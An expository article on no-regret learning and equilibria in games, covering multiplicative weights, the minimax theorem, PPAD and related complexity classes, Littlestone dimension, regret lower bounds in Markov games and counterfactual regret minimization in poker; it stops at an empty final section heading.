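# When no-regret algorithms fail to exist or run efficiently: nonconvex games and the limits of computing approximate equilibria

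## Zero-sum games, regret and what counts as efficient

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Examples include two-player poker and the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. A no-regret algorithm is a rule for choosing actions that, in the long run, does about as well as the best single action would have done. Later work showed that if both players use such an algorithm over many rounds, their average play comes close to an equilibrium.

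The method is fast when each player has few actions, and also in many games with convex payoffs. It has difficulty when a player has too many actions for any computer to go through. It also has difficulty when the actions are points in a continuous space and the payoff is nonconvex, because the best reply to an opponent may lie far from any point that small improvements reach. Both difficulties are common in machine learning, where a single action can be a complete setting of a network's parameters.

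### Equilibrium in a finite game

In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximizer and a minimizer each have N actions. When the maximizer picks action i and the minimizer picks action j, the payoff is G(i, j), a number between 0 and 1. A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If the players draw their actions from mixed strategies p and q, the expected payoff G(p, q) is the average of G(i, j), weighted by the probability of each pair.

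In the game of matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the payoff is 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the loser would do better by turning the coin over. But if both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the expected payoff would still be ½.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite zero-sum game:

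max over p of min over q of G(p, q) = min over q of max over p of G(p, q).

The left side is the payoff the maximizer can guarantee when it announces a mixed strategy before the minimizer replies. On the right side, the minimizer announces first. With pure strategies, going first is a disadvantage. In matching pennies, for example, the left side would be 0 and the right side 1. With mixed strategies there is no disadvantage, and both sides equal the same number, called the value of the game.

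In practice an approximate solution is usually enough. A pair (p, q) is an ε-equilibrium, or approximate Nash equilibrium, if for every action i of the maximizer and every action j of the minimizer

G(i, q) − ε ≤ G(p, q) ≤ G(p, j) + ε.

Neither player can then gain more than ε by switching to another action or mixed strategy, since a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its actions.

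### Regret and multiplicative weights

Now suppose a player plays the same game for T rounds against an opponent who may do anything. In each round, each action has a loss between 0 and 1 (for the maximizer, the loss is 1 minus the payoff). The player's external regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The average regret is the external regret divided by T. A no-regret algorithm has average regret that tends to zero as T grows, against any opponent.

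Having no regret is a modest standard. If an opponent in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, the best single action wins half the time. A player who also wins half the time therefore has no regret, even though anticipating the pattern could have won every round.

The usual no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights. The player starts by giving every action a weight of 1. In each round, the player draws an action with probability proportional to its weight, then calculates the loss ℓ that each action would have had. The player multiplies each action's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where η is a small step size. Over time, the player mostly draws actions that have done well.

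The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let W be the sum of all the weights, L the player's total expected loss, and B the total loss of the best single action. At the start, W = N. If the player's expected loss in some round is m, the new value of W is at most exp(−ηm + η²/8) times the old one, by Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities. After T rounds, then, W is at most N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is also at least as large as the weight of the best action alone, which is exp(−ηB). Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

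L − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). Regret is therefore of order √(T log N), which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average regret is at most √(ln N / (2T)), which tends to zero.

### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) credits Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire with showing in 1999 that no-regret play converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Suppose both players have average regret of at most ε after T rounds. Let p̄ and q̄ be their averaged strategies, which give each action its average probability over the T rounds, and let v be the average payoff over those rounds.

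The maximizer's regret is at most ε, so no single action i would have earned more than v + ε on average. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the average payoff of i against the minimizer's actual play equals its payoff against q̄. Therefore G(i, q̄) ≤ v + ε for every i. By the same reasoning, the minimizer's low regret gives G(p̄, j) ≥ v − ε for every j.

Averaging the first inequality over i with the probabilities in p̄, and the second over j with those in q̄, shows that G(p̄, q̄) lies between v − ε and v + ε. So for every i and j,

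G(i, q̄) ≤ v + ε ≤ G(p̄, q̄) + 2ε and G(p̄, j) ≥ v − ε ≥ G(p̄, q̄) − 2ε.

That is the definition of a 2ε-equilibrium. The minimax theorem also follows. The minimizer can hold the payoff to at most v + ε by playing q̄, and the maximizer can secure at least v − ε by playing p̄, so the two sides of von Neumann's equation differ by at most 2ε. Multiplicative weights can make ε arbitrarily small, so the two sides are equal.

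The argument concerns averages only. The strategies that the players use in any particular round may keep circling without ever settling down.

### The cost of many actions

The running time of multiplicative weights depends on the number of rounds and the computation in each round. Average regret falls below ε once the number of rounds T reaches ln N / 2ε², which grows only logarithmically with N. In each round, however, the player has to update N weights. Hazan and Koren put the total time at about N/ε², leaving out logarithmic factors.

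The table shows what this means for one player who wants an average regret of 0.05. Two such players would end up with a 0.1-equilibrium.

| Number of actions N | Rounds needed | Weight updates in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 139 | 278 |
| 1,000 | 1,382 | 1.4 million |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 2,773 | 2.9 billion |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) | 13,863 | 1.8 × 10³⁴ |

In the last row, each action is a string of 100 bits. The string might encode a route through a network with 100 forks, or a yes-or-no decision on each of 100 items, and a short program could compute the payoff of any pair of strings. Fewer than 14,000 rounds are enough, but a machine that updates 10¹⁸ weights per second would need about 40,000 years to finish a single round. Each extra bit adds only about 139 rounds but doubles the work per round.

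If the players average the actions they drew, rather than the probabilities they drew them with, nearly the same guarantee holds with high probability. So this enormous game has an approximate equilibrium that can be written as a list of tens of thousands of strings for each player, although finding the right strings takes a lot of computation.

A player who can only look up payoffs one at a time cannot, in general, do much better by using a cleverer algorithm. Suppose every payoff is 0, except that one of the maximizer's actions may earn 1 against everything. The value of the game is 1 if this winning action exists and 0 if it does not. Each lookup tests one action, so the player has to test a large share of all N actions to find out whether the winning one exists. If the actions are 100-bit strings, this is like guessing a 100-bit password. Hazan and Koren proved that even with a best-response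 oracle, a subroutine that returns the best action against any given mixture in one step, the time needed is still of order √N in the worst case.

Whether an algorithm is efficient therefore depends on what its running time is measured against. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input. If the input is the full table of payoffs, multiplicative weights is efficient, and so is linear programming, which finds an exact equilibrium. If the input is a short program that computes payoffs for 100-bit strings, the relevant length is closer to 100 than to 2¹⁰⁰, so efficient means polynomial in log N, and multiplicative weights is far from efficient. Some large games do allow efficient algorithms, but only because their payoffs have extra structure, such as being linear or convex.

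### A small nonconvex game

Convexity also matters when each player picks a point from a continuous set instead of an action from a list. A function is convex if its graph curves upward like a bowl, and concave if it curves downward like a dome. Daskalakis's lecture slides, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, cite a classical result of Gérard Debreu (1952) and J. Ben Rosen (1965). An equilibrium in pure strategies, where no player randomizes, exists if each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own action, and if the sets of actions are convex, closed and bounded. In a zero-sum game, the concavity condition means that the payoff is concave in the maximizer's action and convex in the minimizer's.

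The slides then give a simple game in which the condition fails. The maximizer picks x and the minimizer picks y, both from the interval [−1, 1], and the payoff is (x − y)². The maximizer wants to be far from the minimizer, and the minimizer wants to be close. The payoff is convex in y, as the theorem requires, but it is also convex in x, where the theorem requires concavity.

At any pair of points (x, y), the maximizer could raise the payoff to (1 + |y|)² by moving to whichever end of the interval is farther from y, and the minimizer could lower it to 0 by moving to x. The two gains add up to (1 + |y|)², which is at least 1, so at least one player can gain ½ or more. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, not even an approximate one for any ε below ½.

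It does have a mixed equilibrium. Let the maximizer play x = 1 or x = −1 with equal odds, and let the minimizer play y = 0. Against the maximizer's coin toss, a choice of y gives an expected payoff of

½(1 − y)² + ½(1 + y)² = 1 + y²,

which is smallest at y = 0. Against y = 0 the payoff is x², and no choice of x does better than ±1. Neither player can improve, and the value of the game is 1. Only the maximizer has to randomize, since the payoff has the wrong shape for the maximizer alone.

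The example also shows that averaging the points played can fail. Players can safely average their points when the payoff is concave in the maximizer's action and convex in the minimizer's. Here, a maximizer who has played 1 in half the rounds and −1 in the other half would average to x = 0, which earns 0 against y = 0, while playing 1 and −1 with equal probability earns 1. The proof that low regret gives an equilibrium still works, but only if players average probability distributions over points instead of the points themselves.

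Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has a mixed equilibrium if its payoffs are continuous and its sets of actions are closed and bounded, even if the game is nonconvex. But as Daskalakis points out, the equilibrium may spread its probability over uncountably many points. Restricting the players to a grid of points avoids this, but introduces a small error. With points spaced 0.1 apart, the interval [−1, 1] becomes 21 actions, which is easy to handle. But if each player chooses 100 such coordinates instead of one, the grid has 21¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10¹³². The game is now finite, but it has so many actions that multiplicative weights is again impractical to run.

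One might look for two kinds of solution in a nonconvex game. The first is a mixed strategy for each player, over a vast set of actions, such that no player can gain by any deviation. Such strategies exist under Glicksberg's conditions, but they may take far too long to compute. The second is a local min-max equilibrium, a pair of points at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most a distance δ. This guarantee is much weaker, because a player might still gain a great deal from a longer move. In the game above, both gradients vanish wherever x = y, although the maximizer would do far better at the end of the interval. A local equilibrium is attractive because it gives a single point for each player, and someone who trains a neural network normally wants one network rather than a probability distribution over billions of them.

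The obstacles also differ. For mixed strategies, a working method exists, and the difficulty is running it without going through every action. Low regret doesn't help with local equilibria, because the proof produces mixtures, while a local equilibrium requires a single point for each player. Daskalakis states that if the set of allowed pairs is convex, closed and bounded and the payoffs are smooth, there is always a pair of points at which neither player's gradient offers a direction of improvement. But this doesn't show how to find such a pair, and the theory of how hard it can be to find solutions that are guaranteed to exist has its own vocabulary.

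### Problems that always have an answer

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps for some fixed k. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. The general form of this problem is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which are equivalent in the sense that a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast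 algorithm for all.

Unlike the Facebook problem, equilibrium problems always have an answer. Complexity theorists call such problems total search problems, and the class of those with checkable answers is TFNP. Prime factorization is a familiar example. Every whole number has prime factors, and multiplying them confirms the answer, but for large numbers they are hard to find. NP-completeness is a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. If a total search problem were as hard as the NP-complete ones, then whenever a group of 300 mutual friends did not exist, there would be a short proof of that, and few researchers believe that such proofs exist in general.

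In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou proposed a different approach, grouping total search problems by the reason an answer must exist. One of the resulting classes, PPAD, is defined by a problem called End-of-the-Line. It concerns a huge graph whose nodes are all the strings of n bits, each with at most one arrow going out and at most one coming in. The graph is described only by two small circuits, one that computes a node's successor and one that computes its predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v when v is the successor of u and u is the predecessor of v. The all-zeros string has an arrow going out and none coming in. The task is to find any other node at which a line begins or ends.

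Such a node must exist. With at most one arrow in and one out, the graph can only consist of separate lines, closed loops and isolated nodes. The line that starts at the all-zeros string cannot run into itself, because the node where it did so would have two arrows coming in, and it cannot go on forever, because the graph is finite. So it stops somewhere. With strings of three bits, the graph might look like this:

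- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, the line from the starting node
- 010 → 100, a second line
- 001 → 111 → 001, a loop

Here 110 is a solution, and so are 010 and 100, the two ends of the second line. Anyone can follow the arrows through eight nodes, but with 100-bit strings the line may pass through more than 10²⁹ nodes before it stops, and the circuits don't necessarily provide a shortcut.

PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be translated into it in polynomial time, and PPAD-complete if both hold. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point, a point that a given continuous map from a cube to itself barely moves, is PPAD-complete. So is computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game that is not zero-sum. Linear programming solves zero-sum games in polynomial time, given the table of payoffs,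 but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that solves every game without the zero-sum condition.

PLS is a second class of total search problems, in which a solution is guaranteed to exist for a different reason. Each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbors, and the task is to find a candidate that no neighbor beats. Such a candidate exists because a walk that improves the score at every step never revisits a candidate and so must eventually stop, though the walk may be extremely long. The score gives the searcher a measure of progress that PPAD lacks, since someone following a line in End-of-the-Line cannot tell whether the end is near.

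CLS contains the problems that lie in both PPAD and PLS. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) describes how the class relates to ordinary optimization. Gradient descent on a single smooth function stops at a point that the next step would leave in place, so the task is a fixed-point problem, as in PPAD. Each step also lowers the function, so the task is a local search, as in PLS. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding such a point is CLS-complete. This is less of an obstacle to training neural networks than it sounds, because the hardness comes from demanding extremely high accuracy. For moderate accuracy, each step lowers the function by a definite amount, and the number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε. With two opposed players, there is no obvious quantity that falls at every step, because a step that helps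 one player undoes the other's progress.

### What PPAD-hardness assumes

If a problem is PPAD-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. To conclude that no such algorithm exists, one has to assume that PPAD differs from P, which nobody has proved. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check, so if P equaled NP, they would also be easy to find. P ≠ NP is not known to imply that PPAD differs from P, so a proof of the first could leave the second open.

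P versus NP remains unresolved, according to the December 3, 2026 edition of *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine. The previous week, Anthropic and OpenAI had proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, which many experts had regarded as a necessary step toward resolving P versus NP. Fortnow wrote the same day that he believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect one within a lifetime.

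Researchers have good reasons to believe these assumptions, but in October 2026 OpenAI disproved one that many of them relied on, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true, needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm has an exponent of order n log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than any fixed multiple of n once n is large enough, but still far too large for a polynomial running time. The result therefore doesn't refute P ≠ NP or PPAD ≠ P. Researchers had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis, and those now lack a proof, although Fortnow adds that they may well be true.

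## Games in which no algorithm achieves vanishing regret

In some games, a player cannot make average regret tend to zero even with unlimited computing time, so this limit does not depend on assumptions such as PPAD ≠ P. This can happen if the player has infinitely many actions, because the regret bound of order √(T log N) is then infinite. It can also happen in games that last for many steps, because a player may see too little of the opponent's strategy to learn from it.

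### A game without a value

Suppose two players each name a whole number. The maximizer wins, for a payoff of 1, if its number is at least as large as the minimizer's; otherwise the payoff is 0. If the minimizer has to announce a mixed strategy first, the maximizer can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes by naming a large enough number. For example, if the announced strategy picks a number below a million with probability 99%, the maximizer can name a million and win at least 99% of the time. If the maximizer announces first, the minimizer can do the same. Taken as limits, the two sides of von Neumann's equation are therefore 1 and 0, so the game has no value.

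The two players cannot both have low regret. After T rounds, each player can find a number larger than any the opponent named, which would have won all T rounds. Only one player wins each round, so the players have T wins between them, and their regrets add up to 2T − T = T. At least one player therefore has an average regret of ½ or more, whatever algorithms they use.

Infinitely many actions do not always cause this problem. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) describes a game in which Alice picks a whole number and Bob wins only by naming the same one. If Alice picks uniformly at random from the numbers 1 to N, she wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N. The game has a value because she can bring this probability as close to 1 as she likes by increasing N, although no strategy guarantees that she wins.

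### Learning a threshold

Vanishing regret can also be impossible when the actions form a bounded interval. A threshold function on the interval [0, 1] labels a point x as 1 if x is at least a threshold a, and as 0 otherwise. In each round, an adversary names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the correct label. At least one threshold must fit all of the adversary's answers, but the adversary need not choose it in advance.

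The adversary can make every prediction wrong by naming the midpoint of the thresholds that are still possible and then contradicting the learner:

| Round | Point | Prediction | Correct label | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | between 1/2 and 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 | between 1/2 and 3/4 |
| 3 | 5/8 | 1 | 0 | between 5/8 and 3/4 |

Each label halves the interval of possible thresholds but never empties it. After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes, while some threshold would have made none, so the average regret is 1. Randomizing helps only a little, because if the adversary tosses a fair coin for each label, every learner is still wrong half the time on average, and the expected average regret is ½.

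Thresholds are easy to learn if the points are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution. Suppose the learner always uses a threshold between the largest point labeled 0 so far and the smallest point labeled 1. After t points, the learner can make a mistake only if the next point falls between those two. That point would then be the closest to the true threshold on its side, and at most two of the t + 1 points can be. Each of the t + 1 points is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/(t + 1). Over 1,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 14, compared with 1,000 against the adversary.

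When points are drawn at random, the usual measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single point either label but can't give the label 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. A low VC dimension does not guarantee vanishing regret when an adversary chooses the points.

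Rounding the thresholds does not solve the problem either. If there are only c possible thresholds, the adversary can force exactly ⌊log₂ c⌋ mistakes, which is only 19 for a million thresholds (Daga and Ramu, 2026, *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*). But an adversary who isn't restricted to those thresholds can keep halving the gap between two neighboring ones. The best rounded threshold may then be wrong on half of the later points, while an exact threshold is never wrong. The learner has low regret only because it is compared with the rounded thresholds instead of the exact one.

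### The Littlestone dimension

In 1988 Nick Littlestone worked out which classes of functions an adversary can exploit in this way. The adversary's strategy can be drawn as a tree, where each node holds the point the adversary will name and the two branches below it correspond to the labels 0 and 1. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class gives the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension L is the depth of the deepest complete tree the class shatters. Thresholds on [0, 1] shatter the halving tree at every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

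If the labels always fit some function in the class, the best deterministic learner makes min(T, L) mistakes in the worst case. The adversary can force that many by walking down the tree and always taking the branch the learner did not predict. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) restates the min(T, L) theorem.

The standard optimal algorithm makes at most L mistakes. When the adversary names a point x, the learner splits the functions that are still possible into two groups by the label they give x, and predicts the label of the group with the higher dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension L, because joining their trees under x would make a shattered tree of depth L + 1. A wrong prediction therefore leaves a group of dimension at most L − 1, and by the same argument each later mistake lowers the dimension by at least one more.

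When no function fits all the labels, average regret can still tend to zero exactly when the Littlestone dimension L is finite. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a randomized algorithm whose regret is of order √(LT log(T/L)), and *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the logarithm is unnecessary. In these bounds L takes the place of log N. It is never larger than log₂ N, since a shattered tree of depth L has 2ᴸ paths and needs a different function for each. The bounds ignore computing time, which is a separate problem even for a learner with a best-response oracle.

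The standard optimal algorithm sometimes makes predictions that match no function in the class, which isn't allowed in a game because players have to use their own actions. Consider the functions that label one whole number 1 and all others 0. A learner who must commit to one of these functions in each round, without randomizing, can be wrong every time, because if the learner commits to the function for 7, the adversary can name 7 and label it 0. A learner who could predict 0 everywhere would make only one mistake. Chase and Mehalel proved that a learner who randomizes among the functions in the class can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most order L log T, and that some classes require this many.

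Hanneke and colleagues also worked out when games with payoffs of 0 and 1 satisfy the minimax theorem. Each action of one player can be treated as a function that labels the other player's actions with the payoffs. If this class of functions has finite VC dimension, the minimax equation holds in the game and all its subgames exactly when the game contains no infinite triangle. An infinite triangle consists of two infinite lists of actions, a₁, a₂, … for one player and b₁, b₂, … for the other, where the payoff of aᵢ against bⱼ is 1 if i ≤ j and 0 otherwise. This is the game of naming the larger number, with the actions relabeled.

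The condition has to cover subgames because a game can contain an infinite triangle and still have a value. For example, if the maximizer in the number game could also say "infinity" and always win, the value would be 1, but the original game would remain as a subgame. A finite Littlestone dimension L rules out infinite triangles. A triangle with c rows contains c thresholds, which allow an adversary to force ⌊log₂ c⌋ mistakes, so c must be less than 2ᴸ⁺¹.

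### Lipschitz payoffs and grids

A threshold's label jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so two thresholds can be arbitrarily close and still disagree on the point the adversary names. This can't happen if payoffs are Lipschitz, meaning that moving an action changes its payoff by at most a constant times the distance moved.

Suppose each action is a point in the d-dimensional cube [0, 1]ᵈ, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that changing every coordinate by at most ε changes the payoff by at most ε. Divide each side of the cube into intervals of length 2ε and place a grid point at the center of each small cube. Every action is then within ε of a grid point in each coordinate, so the best grid point in hindsight is at most ε per round worse than the best action. The grid has (1/2ε)ᵈ points. Multiplicative weights on the grid therefore has an average regret of at most

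ε + √(d ln(1/2ε) / (2T)).

With ε = 0.05, there are 10 grid points along each side. The next table shows when the average regret falls to 0.1.

| Dimension d | Grid points | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 461 |
| 2 | 100 | 922 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 4,606 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 46,052 |

Regret therefore vanishes in any dimension, but at a cost that grows exponentially with d, sometimes even with a best-response oracle.

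The same calculation applies when the label rises gradually from 0 to 1 at the threshold. If it rises over a distance of 0.001, the payoff can change 1,000 times as fast as in the cube. The learner then needs 10,000 grid points instead of 10, but only about 1,840 rounds. As the rise gets steeper, the number of rounds grows slowly but without limit.

### Games played over many steps

Vanishing regret can also be hard to achieve in games with finitely many states and actions, if each round is a long sequence of moves. In a Markov game, both players choose an action at each step, and their actions and the current state determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. One round, called an episode, lasts H steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions throughout the episode. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a general policy can use everything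 that has happened so far in the episode.

A player who learns after each episode what every policy would have earned can treat each policy as a single action and run multiplicative weights. With 10 states, 2 actions and 30 steps, there are 2³⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, and if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 42,000 episodes are enough for an average regret of 0.05. But a player who sees only what happened in an episode usually can't tell how the opponent would have responded to other moves, and so can't work out what the other policies would have earned.

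For example, suppose that in each episode the learner makes 30 moves, each either left or right, and the opponent has a secret code of 30 moves. At step 31, the opponent gives the learner a reward of 1 if the learner has followed the code exactly, and 0 otherwise. The best Markov policy in hindsight enters the code in every episode. There are about 1.07 billion possible codes, and the learner gets no hint when a guess is partly correct, so after a million episodes its chance of having found the code is still below 0.1%.

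Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved lower bounds on regret in two-player zero-sum Markov games without any complexity assumption. If the learner sees the opponent's actions but not the opponent's policy, the regret over K episodes can be of order min(K, 2ᴴ), even when measured only against Markov policies. This holds for an opponent who always plays the same general policy, in a game with a constant number of states and actions. If the opponent instead picks at random from an unknown set of H Markov policies, the regret can still be of order min(K, 2ᴴ)/H.

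Liu, Wang and Jin give an algorithm for the case where the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. Over K episodes of length H, its regret compared with Markov policies grows as √K and is polynomial in H and the numbers of states and actions. This holds against any such opponent, but the algorithm has to keep a separate weight for every policy it is compared with.

Even if the opponent's policies are revealed after each episode, the learner may not achieve vanishing regret against all general policies. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this using a game with one state and two actions per player. The learner earns 1 by matching the opponent's action at the last step, and nothing otherwise. In each episode, the opponent chooses all H actions by tossing fair coins, so no learner can win more than half the time on average. With H = 31 and 1,000 episodes, however, the opponent's first 30 actions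 are almost certainly different in every episode. A general policy chosen in hindsight can therefore use them to identify the episode and match the last action every time. The learner would need far more episodes to achieve low regret because general policies can respond differently to each of 2³⁰ histories, so even the logarithm of their number is around a billion.

This example is less worrying than the secret code, because the winning policy only memorizes random coin tosses and would be useless in new episodes. The secret code is a real pattern that the learner could have used.

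A more modest goal is to get at least the value of the game, which is the reward a player can guarantee against the best opponent. In the secret-code game, the best opponent would never give the learner a reward, so the value is 0 and a learner who never finds the code has no regret by this standard. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) achieved regret of order K^(2/3) relative to the value, even when the learner cannot see the opponent's actions. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) improved this to order √K. However, its algorithm may have to keep track of (HK + 1)^S candidate predictions, where S is the number of states.

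Vanishing regret can be computationally hard to achieve even when the learner has enough information. Liu, Wang and Jin considered a learner who knows the rules of the game and whose regret is measured only against Markov policies. The opponent picks from a small, known set of Markov policies and reveals each choice afterward. Unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret over K episodes of order K^(1−c) times a polynomial in the size of the game, for any constant c > 0. The proof encodes logical formulas as the problem of finding one Markov policy that does well against a random mixture of opponents.

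### When every player is learning

An opponent with a secret code is contrived. To reach an equilibrium, players need low regret only against each other, and they may all be running the same algorithm. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether this makes the problem easier in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Their results rule out efficient ways of producing a sequence of policies that gives every player low regret when the players randomize independently.

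| Game | What no algorithm can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 players, known rules, Markov policies | Find such a sequence in polynomial time | PPAD ≠ P |
| 3 players, known rules, general policies | Find such a sequence in polynomial time | Randomized polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of PPAD |
| m + 1 players, unknown rules, general policies | Find such a sequence with fewer than 2^Ω(m) queries | None |

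In the first two cases, the sequence has polynomial length and the average regret must be below an inverse polynomial in the size of the game. General policies must also be computable by circuits of polynomial size. In the third case, each query reveals the rewards and next-state probabilities for one combination of state and actions. The required average regret is a small constant divided by m, and the sequence must be shorter than exponential in m. All three results hold even if a central computer chooses all players' policies.

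To prove the two-player result, Foster and colleagues start from a general-sum game whose Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute, and have the players repeat it many times in each episode. Suppose an algorithm produces T policy pairs that give both players low regret. A player who deviates can watch the first few steps to infer which of the T pairs is in use, then play the best reply for the rest of the episode. If none of the pairs ever prescribed an approximate Nash equilibrium, this deviation would gain a lot, so regret would not be low. At least one pair must therefore prescribe an approximate equilibrium at some step and state, which can be found by checking every pair at every step and state.

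General policies can interfere with this argument because they let players punish someone who deviates. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player, a kibitzer, who advises one of the others. The kibitzer earns what that player would gain by following the advice, and the player loses the same amount. Punishment doesn't work because the kibitzer can always avoid a loss. Whether the result holds for two players with general policies remains open.

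The two computational results do not carry over to two-player zero-sum games. If the rules are known, a computer can work backward from the last step, using linear programming to solve a small zero-sum game at each state. If both players then repeat this equilibrium in every episode, neither has any regret. Secret-code opponents still defeat a learner in a zero-sum game, but two cooperative learners can do well.

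Shared random numbers also make the general-sum problem manageable. The players can first learn a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over policies from which no player gains by committing in advance to a fixed policy. They can then use the shared numbers to draw from it together. Without shared numbers, independent learning is possible but slow. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm whose distance from such an equilibrium after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), where H is the number of steps per episode. With H = 10, reducing the error bound by a factor of 10 takes about 20 billion times as many episodes.

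### Why poker escapes

Poker also has many steps and hidden information, yet no-regret algorithms work well for it. A poker strategy assigns an action to every decision point, which is defined by everything the player knows at that moment, including their own cards and all the bets so far. With 1,000 decision points and 3 actions at each, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10⁴⁷⁷. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids listing them by running a small no-regret algorithm at each decision point.

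In the simplest case, a player receives one of 13 cards and then either bets or passes. The player has 2¹³ = 8,192 strategies, but what they do with a king doesn't affect what they earn with a queen. The best strategy in hindsight is therefore the best action for each card, and tracking a separate regret for each card is enough to find it.

In a longer game, a player's earlier choices affect which decision points come up later. The algorithm handles this with counterfactual values. An action's counterfactual value is its expected payoff, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that decision point if the player were trying to reach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that leaving out the player's own probabilities lets the algorithm keep learning at points the player rarely reaches. A common update rule, regret matching, chooses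 actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 3 and 1, the player next calls with probability 75% and raises with probability 25%.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the individual decision points. The proof works backward from the end of the game. At a final decision point, switching to the best action in hindsight gains at most the regret at that point. One decision earlier, the possible gain is at most the regret there plus the possible gains from later decisions. These gains can be added because players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did. Only one sequence of a player's own earlier choices can then lead to each decision point, so the best action there does not depend on the player's decisions in other parts of the game.

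If there are D decision points with A actions each and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, using multiplicative weights at each point gives an average regret of at most D√(ln A / (2T)) after T rounds. With D = 1,000 and A = 3, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes at most about 220 million rounds. Each round updates 3,000 numbers instead of one for each of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ pure strategies. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game reach this regret, their averaged strategies form a 0.1-equilibrium. The averages must weight each round's choices at a decision point by how often the player's own strategy reached that point.

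Counterfactual regret minimization is efficient relative to the number of decision points, which can be enormous. A Markov game has a short description because many histories lead to the same state, but a player with perfect recall has a separate decision point for each history. The method can handle the secret-code game in principle, but the number of decision points doubles with every move, and the learner's own moves alone lead to more than a billion by step 31.

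Merging decision points saves memory but weakens the regret guarantee. Poker programs sometimes merge them by treating similar histories as the same, so the player in effect forgets some of what happened. The best action at a merged point may then depend on what the player did earlier, and low regret at each point no longer guarantees low total regret. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) includes an example in which the algorithm's regret stays high. Markov policies also discard history, since they use only the current state and step.

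## The running time of no-regret play with a best-response oracle

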